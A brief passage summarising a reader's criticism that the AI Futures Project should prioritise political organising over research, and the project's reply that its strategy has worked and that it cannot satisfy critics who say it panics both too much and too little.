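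One reader argued that the AI Futures Project had the wrong priorities and that people who expect disaster within a few years should be organising politically. The reader compared this to propping up a building with buckling beams before researching the best repair. The project replied that its strategy seemed to have worked so far and that other people were better at advocacy. It also said it could not satisfy all its critics, because some accuse it of panicking and others of not panicking enough.
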